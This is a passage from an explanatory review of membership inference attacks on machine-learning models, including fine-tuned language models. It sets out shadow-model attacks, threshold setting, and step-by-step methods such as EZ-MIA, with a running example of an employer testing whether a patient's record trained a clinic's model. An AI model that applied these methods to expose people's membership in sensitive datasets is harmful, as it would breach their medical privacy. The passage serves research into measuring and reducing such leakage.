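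Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, tested an attack in which the shadow models differed from the victim in type and training settings. All the models were graph neural networks, which classify an item partly from the items linked to it. The victims sorted scientific papers by subject, with citations as the links. Each victim was a type called GCN, trained on 35% of the papers. The attacker trained eight shadow models of another type, GAT, on 50% of the papers and with a different optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.

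Every attack's AUC was at least 10 percentage points lower than when the shadow models matched the victim. LiRA's fell by 20 points, the most of any, and at low false-positive rates LiRA did worse than older attacks that train a classifier on the shadow models' outputs. Because three things changed at once, the test can't show how much of the drop came from the architecture.

A version of BASE, an attack Lassila and colleagues had devised, found the most members at low false-positive rates. For records that aren't part of a graph, BASE divides the victim's confidence in the correct class by the shadow models' average confidence. If the attacker starts by assuming a 50% chance of membership, a ratio of r gives an estimated probability of r/(1 + r). So if the clinic's model returns 0.97 for Alice and the shadow models average 0.65, the ratio is about 1.5 and the estimate is about 60%. Lassila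 and colleagues prove that BASE ranks records in the same order as one version of RMIA, the attack from *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*. RMIA also withstood the mismatch better than LiRA did.

Their simplicity may explain this. BASE needs only one average, whereas LiRA has to estimate two means and two standard deviations for each record, and eight shadow models give it only about four scores to fit each curve. Lassila and colleagues found that LiRA improved considerably with 128 matching shadow models, so its 20-point loss may be partly due to having so few. But an attacker who is unsure of the victim's architecture and can train only a few shadow models would do better with a simpler comparison.

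### Training shadow models to copy the victim

KL-LiRA uses the victim's answers once, to choose training settings. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* describes an attack that uses those answers throughout training, so that the shadow models learn to give the same answers as the victim.

The attacker first queries the victim with his own records. He then trains a model on those records to reproduce the victim's confidence vectors, whereas an ordinary shadow model would learn the true classes. For each class, the training loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two models' confidences. The correct class and the most likely wrong class get more weight because they carry most of the information about membership. With 100 classes, each of these two has 11 times the weight of any of the other 98.

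This gives the attacker an imitation of how the victim treats records it hasn't trained on. To see how training on a record changes the scores, he takes the 100 records in each class on which the victim has the lowest loss and trains the imitation further on them, this time with their true classes. He does this with ten models. To judge Alice, he compares the victim's score for her with the average score the imitations gave her before the extra training, and with the average score records of her class received after it. If the victim's score is closer to the second average, he declares her a member.

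In this version, the attacker trains his models before he knows which records he will be asked about. In another version, he already has those records and includes each one in the training data of half his models, as LiRA does. The table shows the share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate. LiRA used 256 shadow models throughout.

| Victim's data | LiRA, records not known in advance | Imitation, records not known in advance | LiRA, records known in advance | Imitation, records known in advance |
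|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.94% | 3.42% | 2.60% | 3.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.71% | 7.32% | 18.03% | 19.82% |
| Purchases, 100 classes | 0.06% | 9.54% | 11.33% | 16.57% |

The imitation attack found more members than LiRA in every case, with less than 5% of the computation. On CIFAR-10, it took about seven hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 142 for LiRA. The improvement in members found was much larger when the attacker didn't have the records in advance. An attacker who can train shadow models on Alice's record can observe its effect directly, so making those models more like the victim helps less.

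To test whether imitation explained the attack's success, the experimenters repeated the attack with ordinary shadow training and changed nothing else. On CIFAR-10, when the records were not known in advance, the share of members found fell from 3.42% to 1.46%. With standard model distillation, an established way of training one network to copy another, the share was 2.46%. More than half of the attack's success therefore depended on imitation, and part of that came from the extra weight on the two informative classes.

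The attack worked only slightly less well when the imitations had a different architecture from the victim. The paper's explanation is that a model forced to reproduce the victim's answers ends up with similar patterns of prediction whatever its internal structure. This is plausible, and suggests that imitation could compensate for a mistake that output matching in KL-LiRA couldn't repair. But the result isn't fairly comparable with the 93% loss, because the four architectures in this study were all convolutional networks, the family to which ResNets belong, and no victim or imitation was a transformer. The attack was more sensitive to the attacker's data, and found a noticeably smaller share of members when the imitations were trained on images from a different source.

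An attacker who rents the victim's service would have trouble using this method, because an automated service normally doesn't let customers replace its loss function. The training scheme in *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks*, in which shadow models share parts of one large network, cut LiRA's training time by about 88%, but it has the same drawback because it requires rebuilding the architecture. The attacker may therefore have to choose between the victim's pipeline, which he can't modify, and a copy on his own computer that he can train to imitate the victim.

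An attacker might be able to use the victim's pipeline and still get some of the benefit of imitation. The experimenters also trained imitations on only the victim's top predicted class, without any confidence scores. These found 2.03% of the members on CIFAR-10, fewer than full imitation but more than ordinary shadow training. A service will accept whatever labels a customer uploads, so the attacker could replace the true classes in his shadow data with the victim's predicted ones and have the service train on them. He might not be able to carry out the second stage, in which he trains the same models further on selected records. Without it, he would have only an "out" curve to compare with the victim's score.

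## Setting the membership threshold without the victim's data: the 2026 re-evaluation

An attacker has to set his membership threshold using his shadow models, even when they closely match the victim's model. If he wants the score that only 1% of non-members exceed, he finds it on his shadow models and assumes that it also holds for the clinic's model.

In most published tests, researchers use their knowledge of each victim's training records to choose the threshold that gives the intended false-positive rate on that victim. In March 2026, Jebreel and colleagues repeated the standard tests of LiRA but took the thresholds only from the shadow models. They also trained the victims more carefully than usual. The careful training weakened LiRA far more than the shadow-model thresholds did, although the thresholds failed badly for a few victims.

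### What a small shift does

Suppose scores on the shadow models are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for non-members and 2 for members. Only 1% of non-members score above 2.33, so the attacker sets his threshold there and finds 37% of members. But the clinic trained its model, whose scores are one unit higher for every record, a little longer. The same threshold now flags about 9% of non-members.

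| Victim's scores | False-positive rate | Members found | Precision if 10% of candidates are members | Precision if 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the shadows' | 1% | 37% | 80% | 27% |
| One unit higher | 9% | 75% | 47% | 8% |
| One unit lower | 0.04% | 9% | 96% | 68% |

In the second row, the attack finds twice as many members, but more than half of its "in" verdicts are wrong even when one candidate in ten is a member. The employer can't tell from Alice's score alone which row applies to him.

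The same one-unit shift raises the false-positive rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter, because a normal curve falls proportionally faster further from its centre. The rate is multiplied by 9 if the attacker aimed for 1%, by 18 for 0.1%, and by about 55 for 0.001%. An attacker who wants near-certainty therefore most needs the shadow models to match the victim's closely.

### LiRA against better-trained victims

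Jebreel and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the 100-class purchase data and a dataset of German traffic signs. For each dataset and training method, they trained 256 networks, each on a random half of the data. They treated each network in turn as the victim and used the other 255 to set the threshold. For each of those 255, they found the threshold that would have given the intended false-positive rate, and they used the median.

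They trained the baseline victims as Carlini and colleagues had. They trained a second group with standard protections against overfitting: dropout, a stronger penalty on large weights and, for images, more altered copies of the training data, such as rotated or recoloured ones. A third group, for images only, combined such measures with transfer learning, which means fine-tuning a public network.

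The next table shows how many members LiRA found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with the threshold still set using the victim's data. The loss ratio is the average loss on new records divided by the average loss on training records.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on new records | Loss ratio | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Baseline | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | Against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.88 | 2.72% |
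| CIFAR-10 | With transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.36 | 0.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | Baseline | 69.3% | 10.16 | 15.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | Against overfitting | 68.2% | 1.50 | 3.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | With transfer learning | 83.6% | 1.84 | 2.37% |
| Traffic signs | Baseline | 98.7% | 1.37 | 0.27% |
| Traffic signs | With transfer learning | 98.9% | 1.01 | 0.11% |
| Purchases | Baseline | 94.9% | 1.70 | 4.49% |
| Purchases | Against overfitting | 93.2% | 1.22 | 0.83% |

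Transfer learning made the image models more accurate and less vulnerable to the attack. The other measures lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on CIFAR-100 and nearly two on the purchase data, so the researchers' claim that this protection does not reduce accuracy is slightly too strong.

A small accuracy gap can hide a leak. The baseline CIFAR-10 model was only six percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones, but its loss was 71 times higher on the new ones. Across 41 configurations, victims with a higher ratio of loss on new data to loss on training data generally leaked more, and Jebreel and colleagues suggest that developers use this ratio as a warning sign that takes little compute. The ratio is only a rough guide, because LiRA found more members for the baseline purchase model than for the CIFAR-10 model with protection against overfitting, even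 though the purchase model had a lower ratio.

In separate tests on CIFAR-10, the researchers varied the measures one at a time. With only flipped and shifted copies of the images, LiRA found 8.5% of members. Blanking out a random patch of each image lowered this to 5.9%, and the best combination of measures lowered it to 1.2% with 93.2% accuracy. An extreme weight penalty made the attack no better than guessing, but the network then classified only 19% of new images correctly.

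The weaker version of LiRA, for targets the attacker learns of only after training his shadow models, found 3.3% of members in the baseline CIFAR-10 victims and 0.5% in those trained with the measures against overfitting. With transfer learning, it was no better than guessing.

### How well the thresholds transferred

The table shows LiRA's results on CIFAR-10 when the threshold was set from the shadow models for an intended false-positive rate of 0.1%. The second column gives the mean and standard deviation over the 256 victims.

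| Training | Actual false-positive rate | Members found | Precision if 10% are members | Precision if 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.10% ± 0.02 | 10.2% | 92% | 51% |
| Against overfitting | 0.19% ± 0.87 | 2.8% | 73% | 22% |
| With transfer learning | 0.11% ± 0.06 | 0.6% | 37% | 5% |

The baseline threshold transferred almost perfectly. With the measures against overfitting, the average false-positive rate was nearly double the intended rate, and its spread was several times the average. This suggests the threshold worked for most victims but failed badly for a few.

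Most of the loss of precision in this table has another cause. If π is the share of candidates who are members, precision is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Against the victims with transfer learning, a perfectly placed threshold would find 0.52% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With π at 10%, that gives a precision of about 37%, the same as with the shadow models' threshold. The attack had too little signal left to be precise about rare members, wherever the attacker put the threshold.

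Jebreel and colleagues blame the thresholds more, which better fits their strictest test. In that test, they aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, which allows a quarter of a false alarm among the roughly 25,000 non-members for each CIFAR-10 victim. A threshold set on the victim therefore has to exclude every non-member, so its precision is 100% by construction. Thresholds from the shadow models produced about one false alarm for every two baseline victims, and precision was still 99% when one in ten candidates was a member.

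With the measures against overfitting, the average rose to about eight false alarms per victim, and the number again varied enormously between victims. Precision averaged 91% if one candidate in ten was a member and 67% if one in a hundred was. These averages give each victim equal weight, including the many with few or no false alarms. If one candidate in ten is a member and we pool the verdicts from all the victims, the published rates imply that only about 43% of the people declared "in" would be members.

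Using a single standard deviation for all records in LiRA, instead of estimating one for each record, removed most of this problem. Against the same victims, this simpler version kept the false-positive rate at 0.002% and found 0.64% of members, compared with 0.22% for the usual version. Its precision was 97% when one record in ten was a member and 80% when one in a hundred was. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that even a well-resourced attacker can't set thresholds reliably, but this result suggests that the choice of attack explains much of the failure.

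Lassila and colleagues also had some success with thresholds estimated on ten simulated victims. The false-positive rate on the real victims was close to the intended 1%, though that is a much easier target than 0.001%.

In the March tests, though, the shadows and the victim shared a training pipeline and a pool of data. A same-service attacker could come close to matching the pipeline if the provider has not changed its methods, but other attackers may do worse. Jebreel and colleagues cite *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* as showing that thresholds transfer poorly between datasets and between architectures.

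### How much precision an attacker needs

Three of the four researchers behind the re-evaluation also wrote the critical review that calls membership inference a weak threat. In the review, Jebreel and colleagues count an attack as reliable only if its precision is at least 95% when one candidate in ten is a member. At lower precision, they argue, a person the attack flags can plausibly deny having been in the data. The simpler version of LiRA passes this test on the CIFAR-10 victims that are protected against overfitting, but the usual version fails.

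The 10% figure is a convention, and the right number depends on what the attacker already knows. An employer screening every applicant might start from 1% or less. If he knows that Alice took several months of sick leave, he might start from 50%. With that starting point, even a verdict from an attack on a model with transfer learning would be right 84% of the time.

The attacker may not need 95% precision either. A precision of 37% is nearly four times the 10% he started with, and an employer who wants to avoid health costs might reject Alice on that basis, without having to prove anything. Most of the people he rejected would not have been the clinic's patients, so low precision also harms people outside the training data. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge in the re-evaluation that an attacker with moderate precision can still find people to investigate further.

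The critical review also rates any attack that needs two or more extra models as high-cost. This seems too strict for small models, since training all 256 CIFAR-10 networks took about 29 hours on one consumer graphics card.

### Whether a second run flags the same records

A clinic might run LiRA on its own model to find out which patients need protection. To test whether the answer would stay the same after retraining, Jebreel and colleagues trained 12 sets of 256 CIFAR-10 models with identical settings but different random seeds, all with the measures against overfitting. For each set, they listed the images that the attack had correctly flagged in at least one victim. They also ranked all 50,000 images by how much each image's scores differed between models trained with it and models trained without it.

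The table gives the number of images on every list as a share of those on any list.

| How they chose the images | Agreement between two runs | Agreement among all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged at 0.001% | 50% | 7.6% |
| Flagged at 0.1% | 52% | 15.2% |
| Top 1% of the ranking | 50% | 11.6% |
| Top 10% of the ranking | 72% | 33.5% |

Requiring agreement among all 12 runs is a strict standard, because a single run can exclude an image. Even so, 134 images were in the top 1% in every run. Any two of the top-1% lists, each with 500 images, shared 330 on average, compared with about five for two random lists of that size. About 70% of the images that dropped out of the top 1% were still in the top 3%. The ranking therefore reflects something lasting about the images, even though the exact cutoff is unstable.

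The researchers counted an image as among the most exposed if the attack detected it in at least half of the victim models trained on it and never wrongly flagged it in the others. Across the 12 runs, 401 images met this standard at least once, but none met it in all 12.

Each run replaced the victim models as well as the shadow models. The results therefore show that retraining can expose different people, which matters to a clinic that wants to protect a short list of patients. They don't show whether two employers attacking the same model would reach the same verdict on Alice, because testing that would require keeping the victim model fixed and retraining only the shadow models. Jebreel and colleagues warn that disagreement between runs doesn't mean a particular deployed model is safe.

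### Corrections to the measurements

Standard tests may overstate the attack for a reason that careful training doesn't remove. Researchers usually draw every training set from one fixed pool of records, and as Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, pointed out in May, the resulting models vary too little. If each training set contains N of the pool's N₊ records, the part of the variance that comes from the choice of records shrinks by a factor of about

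1 − N/N₊.

When each set takes half the pool, as in the March tests, this halves the variance, so the standard deviation is about 0.71 times what it would be with fresh data. If all the variation in the earlier example came from the choice of records, the AUC would appear to be 0.98 when the true value is 0.92.

The same arithmetic could mislead an attacker with a small pool, although Jälkö and colleagues studied only the evaluation of attacks. The attacker would see a standard deviation of 0.71 among non-members and set the threshold at 1.64, expecting to flag 1% of them. If the clinic's model were trained on fresh data, the standard deviation among non-members would be 1, and the same threshold would flag 5% of them.

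Jälkö and colleagues tested the bias on census records and on images of tissue samples. The larger the share of the pool in each training set, the more the usual method overstated the average AUC. Dividing the variance by the factor above largely corrected this for the tissue images. For the census records, it sometimes overcorrected, because some variation comes from randomness in training and doesn't shrink with the pool. A second method, which separates the two kinds of variation by training models on two different shares of the pool, was more accurate on the census data.

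They also found a problem with using one threshold for everybody. The overall false-positive rate is an average of individual rates, which can differ widely. If the overall rate is 0.1%, half the candidates could have a rate of 0.19% and the other half 0.01%. The employer would then be wrong about how much he can trust a verdict on Alice, even if his threshold gave exactly the overall rate he intended.

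Their remedy is to subtract from a record's score the average it gets from models trained without it, then divide by the standard deviation of those models' scores. Every non-member's scores then have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so one threshold gives them all about the same false-positive rate. The usual method overestimated the average share of members found. With the remedy, results from only 64 models were close to a reference value based on 4,096. Jebreel and colleagues used both a fixed pool and a single threshold, so their true-positive rates may be too high for the same reasons.

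### Measuring the shift on the victim itself

Other methods take the comparison scores from the victim instead of from shadow models. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, September 2026) proposes querying the victim with records that resemble the one in question. To test whether Alice's record was in the clinic's data, the employer would submit records of similar patients who were not in it, then check whether her score is unusually high compared with theirs. If the clinic's model gives everyone a score one unit higher, their scores rise as much as hers and the comparison is unaffected.

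The neighbours have to be similar to Alice's record but not near-copies of it. If the model has memorized her record, a near-copy will also get a high score and hide the difference. Rita and colleagues tried choosing similar images from a held-out collection and generating new ones with an image model.

The best version found 85% of members on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The weaker version of LiRA found 97%, and an older method without shadow models or neighbours found 23%. These rates are far higher than those in the March tests because Rita and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the test images. A model is unlikely to assign a high probability to "cat" for a picture of a dog unless it has memorized that example.

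The best version also scores the neighbours on a copy of the model saved early in training, which an outsider wouldn't have. Without that copy, attacks using the two kinds of neighbours found about 75% and 96% of members in the undefended CIFAR-100 models, compared with 99% for the older method. Rita and colleagues chose the best settings for the image generator by looking at the results, which an attacker without labelled members couldn't do. They also measured success at a false-positive rate calculated from known labels. The experiments show that neighbours can help rank records, but not that an attacker could use them to set a threshold.

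An attacker may have a simpler way to set the threshold. Controlling the false-positive rate requires only non-members, and he may have some. Patients who fell ill after the clinic put its model online can't be in the training data. If the employer submits 1,000 of their records and 9% score above 2.33, he can raise his threshold to about 3.33 to bring the false-positive rate back to the intended 1%. For a rate of 0.1% he would need several thousand records, and recent patients may differ from earlier ones. The March tests don't rule out this method, because the attacker in them relied on shadow models alone.

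### The most exposed records

An attack with a low average success rate can still reliably identify the most vulnerable person. Jälkö and colleagues cite 2024 work by Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr in which an attack found 4% of members on average at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but identified one particular record 99.9% of the time.

Threshold errors also matter less for such records. Suppose training on Alice's record raises her average score from 0 to 8 instead of from 0 to 2, and the employer sets her threshold halfway, at 4. If the clinic's model scores every record one unit higher, he will still find her almost every time she is a member, with a false-positive rate of only 0.13%. If one record in ten is a member, his precision is about 99%. He can learn that Alice's record is this distinctive by training some shadow models with it and some without.

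Evidence from medicine suggests that some patients are especially vulnerable to these attacks. A Japanese-language press summary, Nature Asia's *健康科学:医療用AIモデルがもたらすプライバシー上のリスク* (2026), describes attacks on models trained on seven large clinical datasets, including medical images, heart recordings and health records. For the most vulnerable patients, the attacks made almost no errors. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), who ran the study, found that larger models exposed more patients and that under-represented groups, including those defined by disease status or self-reported race, faced disproportionate risk.

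The CIFAR-10 results don't refute this. No image was highly exposed in all 12 runs, but a curated collection with thousands of examples per class may contain nothing comparable to a patient with a rare disease. And a patient exposed in only one of 12 retrainings is still exposed if the clinic deploys that model.

The instability complicates the medical researchers' proposed remedy. According to TUM (2026), Knolle's university, they want developers to assess the risk to each patient before releasing a model. If retraining exposes different patients, a clinic can't assess one version, remove the patients at highest risk, retrain, and assume that the new model is safe. It would have to repeat the assessment on the version it releases.

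## Fine-tuning services for language models

Fine-tuning services for language models are today's closest counterpart to the Google and Amazon services of 2017. A customer uploads example texts, and the provider trains an existing language model further on them and makes the resulting model available through a query interface. The clinic might upload 1,000 patients' letters with its doctors' replies and get a model that drafts replies in the clinic's style.

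A model like this has two sets of training data. The provider gathered the pre-training data, mostly from the web, to build the base model, and the clinic supplied the fine-tuning data. Attacks work much better on the fine-tuning data, because there is far less of it and training usually repeats it several times, so a result for one set is poor evidence about the other.

The attacker also needs more information to start with, because these attacks test a particular piece of text. The employer needs Alice's letter or something close to it, whereas previously her details were enough. An insurer with a copy of the correspondence would be better placed than the employer.

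### What the attacker and the victim share

In 2017, the shadow models and the victim shared only a training procedure. Models fine-tuned from the same base model also start from identical weights. An attacker who picks the clinic's base model therefore avoids the heavy loss from using the wrong architecture. There may be few base models to choose from. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* lists five, all versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

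Customers can set the number of passes over the data, the batch size and a multiplier for the learning rate. OpenAI recommends leaving all three unset at first, so that the service picks them based on the size of the dataset. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* gives similar advice, and the default number of passes also depends on how much data the customer uploads. In Microsoft Azure's *Create a fine-tuning job*, the same three settings default to "auto".

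An attacker who leaves the settings alone and uploads about as many examples as the clinic did will probably get the clinic's settings, if the clinic followed this advice. He can check which settings he got, because the service returns those it used for supervised jobs, according to RubyDoc.info's *Class*, a reference page for OpenAI's software library. A default based on dataset size presumably doesn't depend on chance, unlike the searches in the hyperparameter study. But the clinic may have adjusted its settings after a first attempt, since OpenAI suggests one or two more passes through the training data if the model doesn't follow it closely enough.

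Attackers who are not already active customers can no longer fine-tune shadow models through OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, fine-tuning closed to new customers on May 7, 2026, and to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days on July 2. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models stay available until OpenAI retires their base models, so some victim models will still be available after attackers can no longer train shadow models on the same service. Google Cloud still documents fine-tuning for its Gemini models and several open models.

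### The base model as a reference

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest attack adds up the log probabilities that the victim model gives to the tokens of Alice's letter, and classifies the letter as a member if the total is high. This attack mistakes letters full of stock phrases for members, because any language model gives their tokens high probabilities.

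To correct for this, the attacker scores the same letter with a reference model that has not trained on it, and takes the difference between the two scores. In LiRA, the shadow models trained without a record serve the same purpose, but the attacker has to train dozens of them.

The un-tuned base model is a natural choice for comparison because it differs from the victim only in the fine-tuning. The attacker doesn't have to train it, and under OpenAI's timetable it remains available for as long as the clinic's model does. But fine-tuning on other patients' letters also makes Alice's letter more predictable, since they share a style and vocabulary. The victim may therefore assign her letter a higher probability than the base model does even if it wasn't in the training data. A shadow model fine-tuned on other patients' letters would account for this effect.

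In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) attacked two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 documents from each of six sources. The mean AUC was 0.902 for one model and 0.942 for the other when the attack used the base model as a reference, and 0.609 and 0.638 when it did not. The two versions of the attack also calculate their scores differently, so the base model may not account for the whole gap.

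*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't need a reference. The researchers reason that a model has little left to learn from text it has already trained on. The attacker simulates one more step of training by putting a similar example, or an altered copy of the letter, into the prompt, then measures how much the victim's log-probability for the letter improves. If it improves by 1 for Alice's letter and usually by about 8 for letters from outside the training data, the victim was probably trained on hers.

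On HealthcareMagic, a medical dataset, this attack had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.847 for an earlier attack that also adds text to the prompt. On a set of news summaries, it found 51.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the earlier attack found 19.5%. Like the attacks that use a reference, it requires the victim's probability for every token.

### EZ-MIA and low-rank adaptation

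The largest reported effect of a training choice in this area comes from Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*. Their attack, EZ-MIA, trains no shadow models and uses the base model as its reference:

1. The attacker runs the letter through the victim and the base model, and notes the probability that each gives to every token that actually comes next.
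2. He keeps only the positions where the victim's top prediction is wrong.
3. At each of these, he subtracts the base model's log-probability for the correct token from the victim's.
4. He adds up the increases, adds up the sizes of the decreases, and divides the first total by the second.
5. If the ratio exceeds his threshold, he declares the letter a member.

Suppose the victim mispredicts four tokens, and their log-probabilities have changed by +0.6, +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3. The increases total 1.2 and the decreases 0.3, so the score is 4.

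The attack ignores tokens the model already predicts correctly because training tends to raise their scores less. A training step raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the model gives "biopsy" a probability of 0.95, the increase is proportional to 0.05. If it gives 0.1, the increase is proportional to 0.9, which is large enough to detect even when the model still ranks another word first. Training does not directly raise the scores of tokens in text outside the training data. In a test on a larger GPT-2, the AUC was 0.895 with the mispredicted positions and 0.797 with the others. The exact formula matters less, since using just the share of mispredicted tokens whose probability rose gave an AUC of 0.904.

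Ilić and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning the same models. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W is the grid of weights in one layer, LoRA replaces it with

W + (α/r) × B × A,

and training changes only B and A. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B has 1,000 rows and r columns, while A has r rows and 1,000 columns. With the rank r at 16, training adjusts 32,000 numbers instead of a million. The constant α controls the size of the addition. A model tuned this way has less room to store the details of individual documents.

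The next table gives results for models fine-tuned on 10,000 passages from XSum, a collection of news articles. In the researchers' headline comparison, "detection" means the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 1%, so guessing would score 1%.

| Model | Fine-tuning | AUC | Members found at 1% | Members found at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | Full | 0.993 | 82.6% | 33.1% |
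| GPT-2, 124 million weights | LoRA | 0.553 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion | Full | 0.998 | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion | LoRA | 0.835 | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | Full | 0.999 | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | LoRA | 0.840 | 17.6% | 4.3% |

LoRA reduced the attack to little better than guessing on the smallest model, but it protected the larger models less. The models behind commercial services are even larger.

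The comparison may overstate how much LoRA reduces leakage. The researchers list the same learning rate, 0.0001, for every model, and LoRA usually needs a higher one than full fine-tuning. They don't report how well each version learned the new text, so the LoRA models may have leaked less partly because they had learned less. They also tested only one rank and one value of α.

Their conclusion that the fine-tuning method mainly determines the risk is based on this one dataset, and their other results fit it less well. On AG News, another news collection, the attack identified 46.7% of members in a Llama-2 model tuned with LoRA and 39.4% in a fully fine-tuned GPT-2. In a smaller relative of GPT-2, also fully fine-tuned, it identified only 1.7% of members when the data were Enron emails, but 22.0% when they were medical abstracts. A clinic therefore can't judge its risk only by whether its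 provider uses LoRA.

The number of passes over the data and the size of the training set also affect the attack's success. In a smaller test on GPT-2-XL, the attack found 54.1% of members after one pass and 90.2% after three. In a test with LoRA, the AUC fell from 0.870 to 0.724 as the training set grew from 10,000 passages to 250,000. Google Cloud recommends at least 100 to 500 examples for tuning Gemini, so many real uploads are probably much smaller than any training set in these tests.

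Even the 82.6% figure wouldn't establish whether a particular letter was in the training data. If one candidate in a hundred were a member, about 45% of the "in" verdicts at that threshold would be correct.

### When a service hides the method

Customers who tune Google's Gemini models choose an adapter size, which influences how many weights are trained, so the service evidently trains an added component. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google Cloud lists sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. If these are LoRA ranks, Ilić and colleagues tested only the largest. For another kind of tuning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying examples, Google Cloud says explicitly that the service updates a LoRA adapter.

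An outsider may still not know which method a particular customer chose. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists full fine-tuning and parameter-efficient tuning, which includes LoRA, for Llama 3.3 70B, but only parameter-efficient tuning for Llama 4 Scout. Google Cloud describes full fine-tuning as more expensive to train and serve, which is some reason to guess that most customers use parameter-efficient tuning. OpenAI describes the settings in its fine-tuning guide but does not say whether training changes all the weights.

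If the provider does not disclose its fine-tuning method, the clinic cannot judge its own risk from published results. The provider's documentation would not show whether the clinic's model is like the one for which an attack identified 82.6% of members or the one for which it identified 1.5%.

The attacker can run EZ-MIA without knowing the fine-tuning method, since the attack needs only the two models' probabilities, but he will have trouble interpreting the results. If none of his 50 letters gets a high score, the clinic may not have uploaded any of them, or its model may be fine-tuned with LoRA, in which case the attack finds almost none of the uploaded letters.

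An account with the service should help the attacker. He can fine-tune one model on some of his own letters, hold back others, and run the attack on both groups. He can use the held-back letters to set a threshold, and the share of training letters he then identifies correctly estimates how much the service's method leaks. If customers can choose between methods, he can train one model with each. This takes far fewer models than LiRA, though the threshold could still be wrong if the clinic used a different number of passes over its training data.

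### What the interface returns

EZ-MIA needs the probability that the victim gives to tokens it didn't predict, and not every interface supplies this. Lu and colleagues write that the interfaces to Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok expose log-probabilities for each token. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that many commercial services return only text, and that companies such as OpenAI may give probabilities for only the few most likely tokens.

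Such a short list would weaken EZ-MIA, which uses the positions where the model's top prediction is wrong. In one test on GPT-2-XL, the correct token was not the top prediction at 50.6% of positions, and at 25.9% of positions it was not in the top five. An attacker who saw only the top five would therefore lack the correct token's probability at about half of the positions the attack uses. Ilić and colleagues did not test how well the attack works without these probabilities.

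He et al. devised an attack for services that return only text. At each position in the letter, the attacker gives the victim all the preceding text and takes the first token it generates, so a letter of 300 tokens takes 300 queries. The attacker measures how close in meaning each generated token is to the real one, then converts that closeness into an estimated probability with a formula derived from an open model whose probabilities are visible. The open model stands in for the victim much as a shadow model would, but the attacker doesn't have to train it, and the choice of model changed the AUC by no more than 0.06.

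The attack was tested on two fine-tuned models that other people had published. On one, trained on medical conversations, it had an AUC of 0.87 and found 20.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. On the other, trained on history texts, the figures were 0.74 and 8.9%. An attack that used the victim's real probabilities did about as well on both models.

A service that withholds probabilities and returns only text may still deprive the attacker of his best method, even if he can run a mediocre one. He and colleagues matched only the simple attack, which uses no reference model. Against the fully fine-tuned GPT-2 on XSum, Ilić and colleagues found 5.5% of members with that attack and 82.6% with EZ-MIA.

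A second text-only attack checks whether the victim model can finish the document. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) give a model the first half of a text, ask for 50 or 100 continuations, and measure how much of the real second half appears in them word for word. The attacker can use the closest continuation to judge whether the text was in the training data, because a model is unlikely to reproduce a long passage by accident.

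Hallinan and colleagues tested this on TÜLU, a family of open models fine-tuned to follow instructions. The AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 across the models, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for an attack that used the victim's loss. The members came from datasets that TÜLU's developers selected and the non-members from datasets they rejected, so both attacks may partly have been detecting differences between the datasets.

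When Hallinan and colleagues added a smaller model as a reference, the AUC dropped to between 0.54 and 0.68. They give no figure for the smallest model in each family, which suggests that they used it as the reference. If so, the reference had trained on the same members as the victim, and subtracting its score would have cancelled much of the signal. Using the un-tuned base model as the reference avoids this problem unless the customer's text was already in the pre-training data.

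### Attacks on pre-training data

No provider sells pre-training as a routine service, so an attacker who wants to know whether his novel is in a model's pre-training data would have to build the shadow models himself. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested how well the attack would work if he had them. They trained over 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on sets of up to about 50 million web documents, and ran LiRA with 128 reference models per attack.

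The next table gives the results for models trained in a typical way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size.

| Weights, in millions | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
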